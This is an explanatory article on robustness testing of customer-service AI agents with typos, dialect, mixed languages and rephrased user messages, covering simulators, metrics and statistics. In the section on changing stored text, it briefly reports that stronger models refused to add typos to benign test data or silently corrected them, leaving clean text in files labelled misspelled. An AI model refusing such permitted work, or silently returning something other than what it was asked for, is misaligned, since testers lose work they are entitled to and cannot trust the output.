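# Testing conversational AI with typos, dialect, mixed languages and rephrased user messages

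## Simulated users and the wording of their messages

Developers test many conversational assistants with a simulated user, a language model or other program that plays the customer. The simulated user usually writes tidy standard English, but real customers mistype, write in dialect, mix languages, and speak into phones whose software transcribes them incorrectly. To measure how much this matters, testers change the form of the simulated user's messages, keep the request the same, and count how many tasks the assistant still completes. They call each change a perturbation.

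The table shows six wordings of a customer's request for a different keyboard. The request comes from a customer-service task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark.

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Clean | I'd like to exchange the mechanical keyboard in order #W2378156 for one with clicky switches. |
| Misspelled | I'd liek to exchnage the mechancial keybord in order #W2378156 for one wiht clicky swiches. |
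| Rephrased | Could you swap the mechanical keyboard from order #W2378156 for a model whose switches click? |
| Dialect (Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore) | Order #W2378156 the mechanical keyboard can exchange for one with clicky switches or not? |
| Code-switched (Spanish and English) | Quiero cambiar el mechanical keyboard de la orden #W2378156 por uno con clicky switches. |
| Mis-transcribed | i'd like to exchange the mechanical key board in order w two three seven eight one five six for one with clicky witches |

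A reliable assistant does the same thing with all six. It confirms who the customer is, looks up the order, finds the clicky keyboards in stock, describes the exchange, waits for a yes and submits it. Its replies may differ, and it might reasonably ask one more question about the "witches", but the exchange recorded in the shop's database should be identical.

### How the test runs

Each τ-bench task starts from a written instruction that the simulated user receives but the agent (an assistant that acts by issuing commands to software) does not. The instruction for the keyboard request is roughly: you are Yusuf Rossi, postcode 19122; exchange the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home; if no clicky keyboard is full-size with RGB lighting, take one with no backlight. Yao and colleagues worded the instructions so that each allows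 only one correct result. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that kept failing.

The language model playing Yusuf then writes a message to the agent, a second language model that has the shop's policy and a list of tools. The agent either replies or issues a tool call, a structured command such as a lookup of order #W2378156. After the database returns a result, the agent can make more calls or reply. Yusuf's model receives only the reply, not the tool calls or their results, and writes the next message. This repeats until the simulated user emits a stop marker or the agent has used up 30 actions.

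*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) starts every run with the same user message, and a language model writes only the later user messages. In τ-bench the first message also differs from run to run, so a tester who wants to misspell it has to do so during the conversation.

The score takes no account of how the conversation sounded. A program compares the final database with the one the answer key would produce, and separately checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the task's score is their product:

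r = r_action × r_output

In one task, a customer wants to know how much she could save in each of two ways, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". If either string is missing, the score for the whole task is 0.

Yusuf's task shows how strict the scoring is. An agent built on GPT-4o confirmed his identity, found the right keyboard, got his approval and submitted the exchange. When it then tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool returned an error because the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order. The agent should have collected both items before submitting, and nothing in Yusuf's wording caused this mistake. Only the keyboard was exchanged, so the database did not match the key and the task scored 0.

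Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can score 1 under this scheme without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. *𝜏³-Bench*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, includes corrections to both the airline set and the 115-task retail set. If a faulty key makes an assistant fail a task however the customer spells, that task cannot show a loss from misspelling, so a benchmark with many such tasks makes the assistant look more robust than it is.

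### Same request, same outcome

The logic of a wording test predates language-model agents. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it from software engineering for their testing tool CheckList. Their invariance test checks that the output stays the same after a change to the input that should not affect it, while their directional test uses a change that should push the output in a known way. For a system that rates the mood of tweets, an invariance test might check that changing "thanks" to "thakns" leaves the rating the same, and a directional test might check that adding "You are lame" does not make it more positive.

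An invariance test needs no answer key because it compares an assistant's outputs for two wordings of the same message. However, an assistant that fails with every wording also passes the test, so testers of agents need the score on unaltered messages (the clean baseline) alongside the score on altered ones.

A conversational agent should reach the same outcome each time, meaning the same final database and the same information given to the customer, even if its wording differs. But outcomes vary even when testers don't alter the user's messages. The GPT-4o agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it would solve the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. They had set the agent to its most repeatable mode and let the simulated user vary its phrasing, so much of the variation probably came from the user's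 messages. Not all of it did, because models do not give perfectly repeatable output even in that mode, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

In a sense, τ-bench has always tested the effect of wording, but without controlling how the wording varies. With a perturbation, the tester decides what changes and by how much. The tester still has to compare success rates over many runs, because a single pair of conversations could differ by luck.

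### Form, content and attack

These tests depend on the request staying the same. A customer who leaves out the order number, or who decides halfway through to ask for a refund, has changed the content, and a good assistant should respond differently. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studies users who change their intent, but its check on the simulated user also suits a wording test. Paraphrases were acceptable as long as the message delivered the information the task required, which 2,284 of 2,317 messages did.

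A small edit can keep a message's meaning or change it. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) start from "everyone loves dogs". The variants "evryone loves dogs" and "dogs are loved by everyone" keep the meaning, while "no one loves dogs" reverses it. In τ-bench's shop, customer service handles returns and exchanges as separate operations with separate tools and rules, so a paraphrase that turns "exchange" into "send back" has arguably changed the request, even if it sounds natural.

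Names and codes are the hardest case. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) added typos to requests for tool-using agents and had a judge rate whether the intent stayed the same. The right tool call was still obvious when "help" and "the" were misspelled in a request for four UUIDs (a kind of identifier). When typos in a request about a hospital appointment produced "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", the judge found the intent unchanged but the details of the call ambiguous.

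The usual remedy is to treat such strings (names, numbers, addresses or codes) as protected literals, which the perturbation must leave unchanged because the correct answer depends on them. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, protect numbers from their simulated typing errors for this reason. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because people do mistype their own names, and on the phone, as Sierra describes, one misheard letter in a confirmation code is enough to make authentication fail. It is fair to test such errors too, but the assistant should then ask again, and the test measures how well it recovers.

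Simulated users also make unplanned content errors. In one published τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer gave an email address that was not in the database, and the agent recovered by asking for a name and postcode. *J-tau* (2026), a similar Japanese benchmark, used another language model to count such errors. With the simulator it adopted, 62.8% of the conversations in one comparison contained at least one user error, and 23.9% contained an error that affected the result. A tester therefore cannot attribute every failure in a misspelled conversation to the misspelling, and has to run the clean version with the same simulator to see how many tasks fail anyway.

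Tests also differ in how the tester picks the edit. Hu and colleagues describe typing and transcription errors as "systematic and benign", by-products of ordinary use. Adversarial testing searches for the edit that does the most damage, sometimes by using the model's internal calculations. Testing with ordinary errors and adversarial testing can give very different failure rates for the same assistant. Suppose exactly one of a message's 200 possible one-letter typos breaks the assistant. A customer who makes one of those typos at random has a 1-in-200 chance of causing the failure, while a search through all 200 will always find it. A business can use the first figure to estimate how often its customers will have trouble, and the second to judge what an attacker could do. Rabanser and colleagues, who give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of harmless rewording, exclude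 attacks from their measurements.

### From sentences to conversations

Much of this research began in machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on text with natural and synthetic errors. The natural errors were real misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing. For the synthetic errors, they swapped letters, scrambled words or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. On German-to-English translation, one leading system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 34.2 on clean text to 10.7 with natural errors and 3.4 with one letter swap in every word of four letters or more. A German speaker translated a scrambled passage without difficulty. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural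 Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) recovered between 20% and 50% of the quality lost to natural errors by adding artificial errors to the training text. By 2020 typo tests were a routine part of CheckList, where Ribeiro and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring characters changed the outputs of five sentiment systems in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases.

In those tests, a system received one text and returned one translation or label. Simulated users already existed, but the early ones followed rules or statistics and served mainly to train dialogue systems, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Language models made it practical to simulate open-ended customers, and τ-bench linked their conversations to actions whose results could be checked. Sierra followed it with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, the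 latter adding voice calls and searches through company documents. The version in Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) has 375 tasks in four domains. Other benchmarks, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), also pair a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant. When Zhou and colleagues ran τ-bench with 451 real people, they found that the simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, which is a good reason to vary the simulated users' wording deliberately.

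In a conversation, an assistant that is unsure of a word can ask about it, so some errors that would spoil a single answer only add an extra message. Other errors affect the rest of the conversation. For example, if the agent gets the customer's name wrong at the identity check, it never reaches the customer's request.

### Tokens

Spelling matters partly because most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values that represents the token in its calculations. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries, for one that works on single bytes, to more than 256,000.

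Developers usually build the vocabulary from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with the smallest symbols, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. "Dogs" may be one token or "dog" plus "s", depending on the tokenizer.

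A typo can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, which becomes "you" and "neg" when someone types "youneg". Neither piece is related to age. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe (2026) counted 22 distinct tokens in the GPT-4 tokenizer's output for variants of "strawberry". A model has to learn from examples that all these sequences stand for one word, and it may have seen many examples of a common typo. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "teh" is so frequent on the web that a tokenizer trained there may well give it its own token. The number of wrong letters is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar a misspelling is to the model.

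The other wordings in the table change the tokens differently. The rephrased message replaces many tokens, but the new ones are common and appear in a normal order. The Singlish version keeps most of the clean message's words but rearranges them, and the code-switched version combines common words from two languages.

The effect is clearest in numbers. GPT-4's tokenizer splits runs of digits into groups of three from the left, so Yusuf's order number, 2378156, becomes 237, 815 and 6. If he leaves out the 3, it becomes 278 and 156. A person would see one missing digit, but none of the tokens the model receives for the number match the original ones.

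## How errors are put into a simulated conversation

A tester can make a simulated customer, Yusuf Rossi, misspell his request for a keyboard in four ways. The tester can alter a stored message before the test starts, tell the model playing Yusuf to make mistakes, run that model's messages through a program that adds typos, or use a model that already writes like a careless customer. The choice affects how precisely the tester controls the errors and whether the agent can ask what Yusuf meant.

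### Changing stored text

The simplest method is to alter a written request once and save the result, so that every assistant receives the same text and a person can read it all beforehand. *AgentRobustBench* did this with 199 requests. A language model added two to four typos to each, with instructions not to change numbers, dates, proper nouns or technical terms.

The benchmark used GPT-5 mini for paraphrases but the older GPT-4o mini for typos, because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them. Silent correction is worse than refusal, which a tester would notice, because it leaves clean requests in a file labelled "misspelled" and makes the assistant look more robust than it is. GPT-4o mini also misspelled names, such as "Jonh", despite its instructions. Comparing each altered request with the original easily catches both silent corrections and misspelled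 names.

A stored request covers only one message. To test longer exchanges, a tester can store a whole conversation, alter the customer's messages, keep the recorded replies and have the assistant write only the next reply. WildBench, a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations, uses this format, though without added errors. Replaying a conversation this way takes little compute and gives every assistant the same input.

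However, the recorded replies come from an assistant that read the clean messages. Suppose the tester garbles the order number in Yusuf's second message. The recorded assistant still looks up the right order, so the assistant being tested can find the correct number in the history. If it asks Yusuf to check the number, the recording doesn't contain his answer. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, instead sets up a specific error at the start, so that every agent must recover from the same one.

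### Asking the simulated user to make errors

In a live test, the easiest method is to tell the simulated user to type badly. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, wrote a persona who types carelessly, makes typos in "roughly 1 in 5 words" and is told not to correct them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) used a milder prompt, which mentions that people make typos and find typing an effort but sets no rate.

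Both prompts change more than the spelling. The careless typist also leaves out words and asks confused questions, and the milder prompt tells the user to spread information over several messages. That may suit a study of realistic users, but in a wording test the tester can't tell whether the typos caused a worse result.

The requested rate is also a poor guide to the actual one. The clearest measurements come from speech. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, asked three models to play telephone callers who hesitate occasionally, in about half of their sentences or in most of them. They then counted fillers such as "um" and "uh" per 1,000 words:

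| Requested frequency | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | 19 | 25 | 37 |
| About half of sentences | 33 | 75 | 64 |
| Most sentences | 35 | 74 | 75 |

At each setting, one model produced about twice as many fillers as another. Two of the three models produced similar amounts whether the prompt said "half" or "most". GPT-4o mini also put nearly two-thirds of its fillers on the first word of a message, and the rest of the message was mostly fluent. Typos may not follow the same pattern, but testers should count them in the generated messages rather than assume they match the number in the prompt.

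More detailed instructions only partly help simulated users write like real people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users profiles of real people, covering details such as message length and grammar. The profiles made the messages more realistic, but the simulated users still struggled to make grammar mistakes.

Every extra instruction can also make it harder for the simulated user to convey the right request. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search hospital records, reran conversations in which the simulated user had made a mistake. The user had left out a required detail in 41.8% of these errors and had broken the style rules, for example by using AI-like phrases, in 15.4%. Asking the model to fix one kind of error sometimes introduced another.

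### Altering each message after it is written

A tester can instead let the simulated user write normally and have a small program add errors before the agent receives the message. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tested language models as judges of noisy text, the program selects each word with probability p, then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swaps two adjacent letters or deletes a letter. With p = 0.1, a 20-word message contains two altered words on average, though a given message may have none or five. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reduces this variation by adding typos until the text has a target number of them or the program runs out of attempts.

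Wang and colleagues built a similar filter for spoken hesitations. At each gap between words, it inserts one with a probability of up to 0.2, depending on the setting. Half are fillers, 30% are repetitions ("I- I need") and the rest are pauses. At four evenly spaced settings, the filter produced 28, 47, 65 and 84 fillers per 1,000 words, a much steadier increase than prompting achieved.

The filter also seeds its random numbers with the text of the message, so the same message always gets the same errors. This makes a replay exactly repeatable, but the clean and misspelled versions of a live conversation can still diverge, because Yusuf's model writes a different next message if the agent responds differently to a misspelled one. A user who repeats a sentence word for word will also repeat the error, however often the agent asks. Including the turn number in the seed would prevent this.

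Wang and colleagues add the errors only to the messages the agent receives and keep the simulated user's own history clean. If the model playing the user saw its altered messages, it might imitate the errors or start apologising for them.

Rules control the number of errors well but don't account for meaning. A letter swap can turn "form" into a different word, "from", and the hesitation filter sometimes separates a verb from its pronoun, where a speaker would be unlikely to pause. The filter also can't produce longer self-corrections. A language model can write a plausible phonetic misspelling or rephrase a whole request, which simple rules can't do, but it may add too many errors, too few or none. Rules are better for typos, where the number of errors matters. Paraphrases usually require a model, and it is safest to generate and check them in advance.

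Some simulators already use a model to edit the simulated user's messages. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents in multi-turn dialogue, an automatic checker flagged 42.7% of 1,272 simulated messages for problems such as repetition or ignoring the context, and a second step rewrote nearly all of the flagged messages. Human annotators preferred the rewritten version in 76 of 120 pairs. This kind of editing could remove deliberate misspellings, so the step that adds errors should run last.

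### Training or steering the simulated user

A developer can train a model on messages people actually wrote instead of describing a careless typist. Suh and colleagues started with about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They removed duplicates, conversations in other languages and ones with formulaic openings, which left about 301,000. Another model summarised what each user wanted. They then trained a user model to predict the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would leave.

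The model learns spelling, phrasing and pacing together, so the tester can't adjust the typos alone. To isolate their effect, the tester can correct the spelling in the model's messages and run both versions. Suh and colleagues' trained model also sometimes repeated its previous message, so they had to detect the repeats and generate again with more randomness. They warn that it may behave unrealistically when an assistant takes the conversation in a direction the training data doesn't cover. They expect it to suit τ-bench poorly, because it learned from open-ended chats with a short summary of the user's aim, while τ-bench customers have to follow long, specific instructions.

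Customer-service data would address part of that problem. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a user model on 8,040 real customer-service conversations, then trained it further in conversations with a fixed assistant. The model earned rewards for matching how the real customer's willingness to leave contact details rose and fell, and for matching its final level. This training shapes the simulated customer's decisions over a whole conversation, but none of the rewards concerns spelling.

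Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Developers record that activity in two contrasting situations, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference back, scaled up or down. TraitBasis uses this approach to give simulated users traits such as impatience. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to make a model write less like an assistant. They had the model reflect on 720 real dialogues, once as the user and once as the assistant, and used the difference in its internal activity between the two roles.

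The steered messages were shorter and more informal, but the strength setting controls only a general tendency, not how many words will contain a typo. When the model played a mathematics student at the highest strength, 24.7% of its messages contained a mistake, compared with 9.7% for real students, and it followed individual user profiles less closely. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with models available only through a company's interface. For a test of spelling alone, a filter is simpler and more precise.

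### What only a live conversation shows

In a live conversation, small error rates add up. Suppose Yusuf types eight identifiers, such as order numbers and postcodes, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing an error. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

or about 34%. A replay that restores the clean history after every turn hides this. It would report that 95% of identifiers were correct, even though about a third of customers had typed at least one wrong.

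An agent can reduce these errors by asking the user to repeat any identifier that seems wrong. If it noticed 80% of the errors and always got the right identifier on the second attempt, 1% of identifiers would stay wrong, and about 8% of conversations would contain an uncorrected error. A single-message test gives no credit for these corrections and may count the agent's question as a failure.

The user's answer to a clarifying question can contain errors too. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tested a spoken system that asks about words it may have misheard. On one set of noisy recordings, its questions removed about 30% of the transcription errors when the user's answers also went through speech recognition, and more than 45% when the system received the answers as perfect text. A tester who misspells only the first message will therefore overestimate how well the system recovers from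 errors.

A simulated user told to make typos may also make fewer of them as a conversation goes on, and may well be writing clean prose by the tenth message. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, Jeong and colleagues found that a model's internal activity became less user-like as each conversation went on, whichever of four prompts they used. They did not count typos, but in a separate test their measure was moderately correlated with how closely the model's writing resembled a real user's. A rule-based filter adds errors at a constant rate, which is another reason to prefer it. With any other method, the tester should count errors in each turn.

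### Protecting names and numbers

If the tester protects all eight of Yusuf's identifiers, the 34% falls to zero. The test then measures whether the agent understands misspelled ordinary words, but not whether it notices a wrong order number.

Protection is meant to keep the scoring fair. If a filter changes #W2378156 to #W2378165, an agent that looks up the second number has followed the customer's message, yet any resulting failure counts against it. Wang and colleagues also protect email addresses and numbers, because stumbles inside them could make the agent's speech recognition look worse than it is.

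The drawback of protecting words is that the test omits the most consequential errors and leaves some messages unchanged. When the agent asks Yusuf to identify himself, he might reply "Yusuf Rossi, 19122". Every word in that message is protected, so it stays clean however many errors the test is set to add.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a literal. Wang and colleagues' filter skips words that contain a digit or an @ sign, which would protect Yusuf's order number but not his surname. The multilingual typo generator takes a list of strings to avoid, and a tester could compile one from each task's instruction and answer key. A sensible rule is to list only the strings the agent has to copy exactly. The right result also depends on words the agent has to understand, such as "exchange", "keyboard" and "clicky", but if the filter avoids those as well, the typos can fall only on words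 that hardly matter.

*SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator of users who speak, includes wrong identifiers without making the task impossible. It splits long identifiers into segments and uses rules to introduce mistakes with a probability of 0.20. The user gives the wrong segment and corrects it in the next turn, with a phrase such as "Wait, I meant...". The user therefore always supplies the correct value, but the agent never has to find the mistake itself.

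A harder version would leave the wrong number uncorrected until the agent questions it. Yusuf's model still has the correct number in its instructions and can supply it when the agent reports that the lookup failed. The tester only has to make sure the wrong number doesn't belong to another order in the database.

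## Checking that the meaning is unchanged and measuring the drop

When a tester alters a user's message, a failure counts against the assistant only if the message still asks for the same thing. *GLARE* (2026), a system that turns plain-English questions into database queries, produced the right query for 79.6% of misspelled questions but only 42.6% of questions with words removed. The second figure is a poor measure of robustness because some of the removed words were needed to work out the right query.

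### Checks on a rewritten request

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran several checks on every altered request before using it. They tested email assistants on three benchmarks: EnronQA (questions about an email archive), ToolTalk (conversations with a tool-using agent) and WorkBench (office tasks). A language model rewrote each request in ten styles, such as indirect, formal or long-winded, and a rule-based program produced versions in four varieties of English. The table lists the checks, with invented examples based on Yusuf's request.

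| Check | Who decides | A rewrite that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and protected literals are intact | A program | One that leaves out #W2378156 |
| The request is the same | A language model | "Does order #W2378156 include a keyboard with clicky switches?" |
| The intended style is present | A language model | A "formal" version that starts with "hey" |
| A real person might have typed it | A language model | "Clarification is sought regarding the exchangeability of the keyboard in order #W2378156." |

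The second check uses GPT-5.4 to classify whether any correct answer to one version would also be correct for the other. For dialect, the style check instead requires changes in at least two grammatical features from a published atlas of English varieties.

Between 93% and 99% of the rewrites passed on each benchmark. The main exception was the indirect style on WorkBench, where only 64 of 90 passed. Those tasks name a specific record to change, and a hint often leaves it out, much as "I do miss a clicky keyboard" leaves out Yusuf's order number. The detailed results still list 90 items for that condition. They probably overstate the harm of indirect wording if they include the failed rewrites, but understate it if the original requests replaced them.

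Two of the authors also answered the three judgement questions themselves for 120 rewrites, 20 in each of six styles. They gave the same answer for every rewrite on whether the request was unchanged, for 82.5% on style, and for 80.0% on whether a person might have written it. People can evidently answer the first question consistently, but this agreement doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 is right. The sample contained no dialect versions.

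Otmakhova and colleagues used human annotators instead. For their classification tasks, annotators first rejected texts that lacked the intended change or no longer read fluently. For most types of change, 70% to 90% of the texts passed. Annotators then solved each altered item without seeing the original answer, and the researchers dropped items marked "Not sure". This catches changes in meaning without anyone comparing two texts. Checking agent tests this way would take a lot of work, because a person would have to complete the whole task.

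### What the checks miss

Even a few rewrites that change the request can account for much of a measured drop. Suppose 1% of rewrites do this and the assistant fails all of them, while harmless rewording causes failures on another 3% of items. A quarter of the drop then comes from the rewrites that changed the request.

Hu and colleagues read 20 maths problems from HIVE, their suite of typing and speech errors. A model had solved each problem in writing but failed a conversational spoken version. An automatic judge had passed all 20 rewrites, but three had changed the problem. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which had also written most of the rewrites, so it may have misread some problems the same way both times.

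They also recalculated their results using only the items whose meaning the judge considered unchanged. For rewrites that compressed a spoken question into a short textbook one, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 24.1% to 14.9%, so changes in meaning may explain more than a third of the original loss. For conversational rewrites, the loss barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

Filtering can also distort a result. When Hu and colleagues moved the question in front of the facts, the loss was 3.0% on all items but 23.3% on those that passed the judge. Reordering should preserve the meaning of nearly every problem, so the items that passed may be unrepresentative. It is safer to report both figures and the number of items used for each.

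Strict checks also tend to let through mostly mild changes. A judge may reject a badly misspelled message because it can't read it, even though a person could. The remaining messages are those a language model understands, so the assistant will probably understand them too. Chen and colleagues avoided a similar problem with their human-likeness check. They recorded its verdicts on ungrammatical rewrites but did not use them to reject any, because rejecting the unnatural ones would have left the mildest. Only 76.2% of the ungrammatical rewrites they used on EnronQA passed this check. They skipped it for long-winded requests, where the padding itself looks artificial. A tester who varies the typo rate should therefore report how many messages pass at each rate and have a person read some of the rejected ones.

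### Measures of the drop

Once the messages have passed, the tester runs both versions of each item and scores each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. An item "breaks" if it succeeds only in the clean version, and is "fixed" if it succeeds only in the altered one. With n items, and with "clean" and "perturbed" standing for the two success rates in per cent:

paired drop = clean − perturbed = 100 × (broken − fixed) / n

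relative drop = 100 × (clean − perturbed) / clean

flip rate = 100 × (broken + fixed) / n

Take an invented test of 400 items, of which an assistant completes 360 in the clean version. Misspelling breaks 20 and fixes 7.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean success | 90.0% |
| Perturbed success | 86.75% |
| Share broken | 5.0% |
| Share fixed | 1.75% |
| Paired drop | 3.25 points |
| Relative drop | 3.6% |
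| Flip rate | 6.75% |

The same loss in points is a larger relative drop when the clean score is lower. Falls from 90% to 80% and from 20% to 10% are both 10 points, but the first is a relative drop of 11% and the second is 50%. Papers use both measures. GLARE reports the share of the clean score that remains, which is 100% minus the relative drop. Otmakhova and colleagues prefer the flip rate, which they call "unrobustness". They argue that a model that succeeds only after a rewording still depends too much on the wording.

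With several rewordings of each item, a tester can also measure consistency:

consistency = 100 × (items with the same outcome in every wording) / n

An assistant that always fails shows no drop, just as it would pass an invariance test, so testers should also report the share of items that succeed in every wording. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) has the same weakness because it treats disagreement between repeated tool calls as a sign of uncertainty. In one case, an agent that had to average a list of decimal numbers wrongly called a tool for whole numbers all five times, so there was no disagreement to detect.

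### Could the drop be chance?

The exact McNemar test looks only at the 27 items whose outcome changed. If misspelling had no effect, each of them would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 7, in either direction. Writing C(27, i) for the number of ways to choose i items from 27:

p = 2 × [C(27, 0) + C(27, 1) + … + C(27, 7)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.019

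A result this lopsided would occur about one time in 50 by chance. The same 3.25-point drop can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many items changed. If 13 items broke and none were fixed, p is about 0.0002, but if 60 broke and 47 were fixed, it is about 0.25. Pairing also matters, because comparing 90% with 86.75% as two separate samples would give a p of about 0.15.

The coin-toss argument applies only when each version has a single success or failure. Chen and colleagues ran their agents three times on each task, so a task could score one-third or two-thirds. For these scores they used a paired bootstrap. They averaged the runs and subtracted the clean average from the altered one for each task. Then they drew a new set of tasks at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and calculated the average difference for that set. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of these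 averages gives a confidence interval, and the p-value is twice the share of averages on the less common side of zero. The draw has to pick whole tasks because three runs of one task are not three independent tasks.

For the invented example, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 0.75 to 5.75 points. Its p-values become too small when few items change. If five of 400 items break and none is fixed, the bootstrap p-value is about 0.013, while the exact test gives 0.06. Chen and colleagues used the exact test on EnronQA, where each question was run once, because fewer than 10 items had changed in 20 of 114 comparisons.

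Testing many kinds of wording makes a false alarm more likely. Chen and colleagues compared 14 altered conditions with the clean one on three benchmarks, or 42 comparisons for their main model, and did not correct the p-values. If wording had no effect at all, about two of the 42 p-values would still fall below 0.05. As a control, they included plain rewrites with no marked style, and only one of those 12 comparisons fell below 0.05. Hu and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests and relaxes the limit step by step for the rest. If the invented result of 0.019 were the smallest of 14 p-values, it would not qualify, because the limit would be 0.0036.

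### The noise floor

Hu and colleagues also scored the same clean questions twice without changing anything, and 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. The models always chose the most likely next token, but processing questions in batches causes tiny differences in the arithmetic, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

In a test of 400 items, a 7.5% floor means 30 flips, more than the 27 in the invented example. Its flip rate is therefore no evidence that misspelling did anything. The paired drop is more informative, because random flips go both ways and largely cancel. If they are equally likely in each direction, the standard deviation of the net change is 100 × √(0.075 / n) points:

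| Items | Expected random flips | Net change in 95% of tests with no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | within about 7.6 points of zero |
| 100 | 8 | within about 5.4 points |
| 400 | 30 | within about 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 75 | within about 1.7 points |

A single run of 100 items can't reliably detect a two-point loss from typos. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which makes an agent's tools fail rather than altering the user's wording, reports a similar limit. With sets of 50 to 114 tasks, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is 5 to 7 points. Several of the smaller drops it measured, between 1.8 and 5.3 points, could be zero.

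The amount that results vary between identical runs differs from system to system, so a tester should measure it by running the clean version twice. Hu and colleagues used small models and single questions. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) ran larger models 20 times on requests for tool calls, and 10% to 22% of outcomes changed at least once, depending on the model. Live conversations probably vary more, because the simulated user's messages also change.

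Repeated runs lower the floor. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging k runs per item divides the prediction variance by k but leaves the data variance unchanged. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With single, unpaired runs, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for a tester to detect the difference. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

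Wang's rule of thumb for a paired comparison with one run per item is that the standard error is about √(a(1 − a) / n), where a is the success rate and n is the number of items. For 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, that is 7 points, so a drop would have to be about 14 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise. The rule comes from comparing different models. Two wordings given to the same model should produce more similar results, so the rule probably overestimates the standard error slightly here.

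Repeats also help to identify which messages cause failures. In the invented example, seven items improved after misspelling, presumably mostly by chance, so a similar number of the 20 that broke may also have done so by chance. Before reporting that a typo caused one of these failures, the tester should run both versions of the message several more times.

### When the grader causes the drop

A paired comparison cancels grading errors that affect both versions equally, but not errors that depend on the wording. Exact-match graders make many errors of the second kind because assistants often copy the user's words into their tool calls.

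Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, rephrased 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. One rewrite changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL". The answer key included "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the grader marked agents wrong for giving a correct location. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 96.5% to 82.5% across the set. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values like this one, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to the grader. They had reviewed 50 of the rewrites by hand and found no change in meaning, so checking the meaning would not have prevented this problem.

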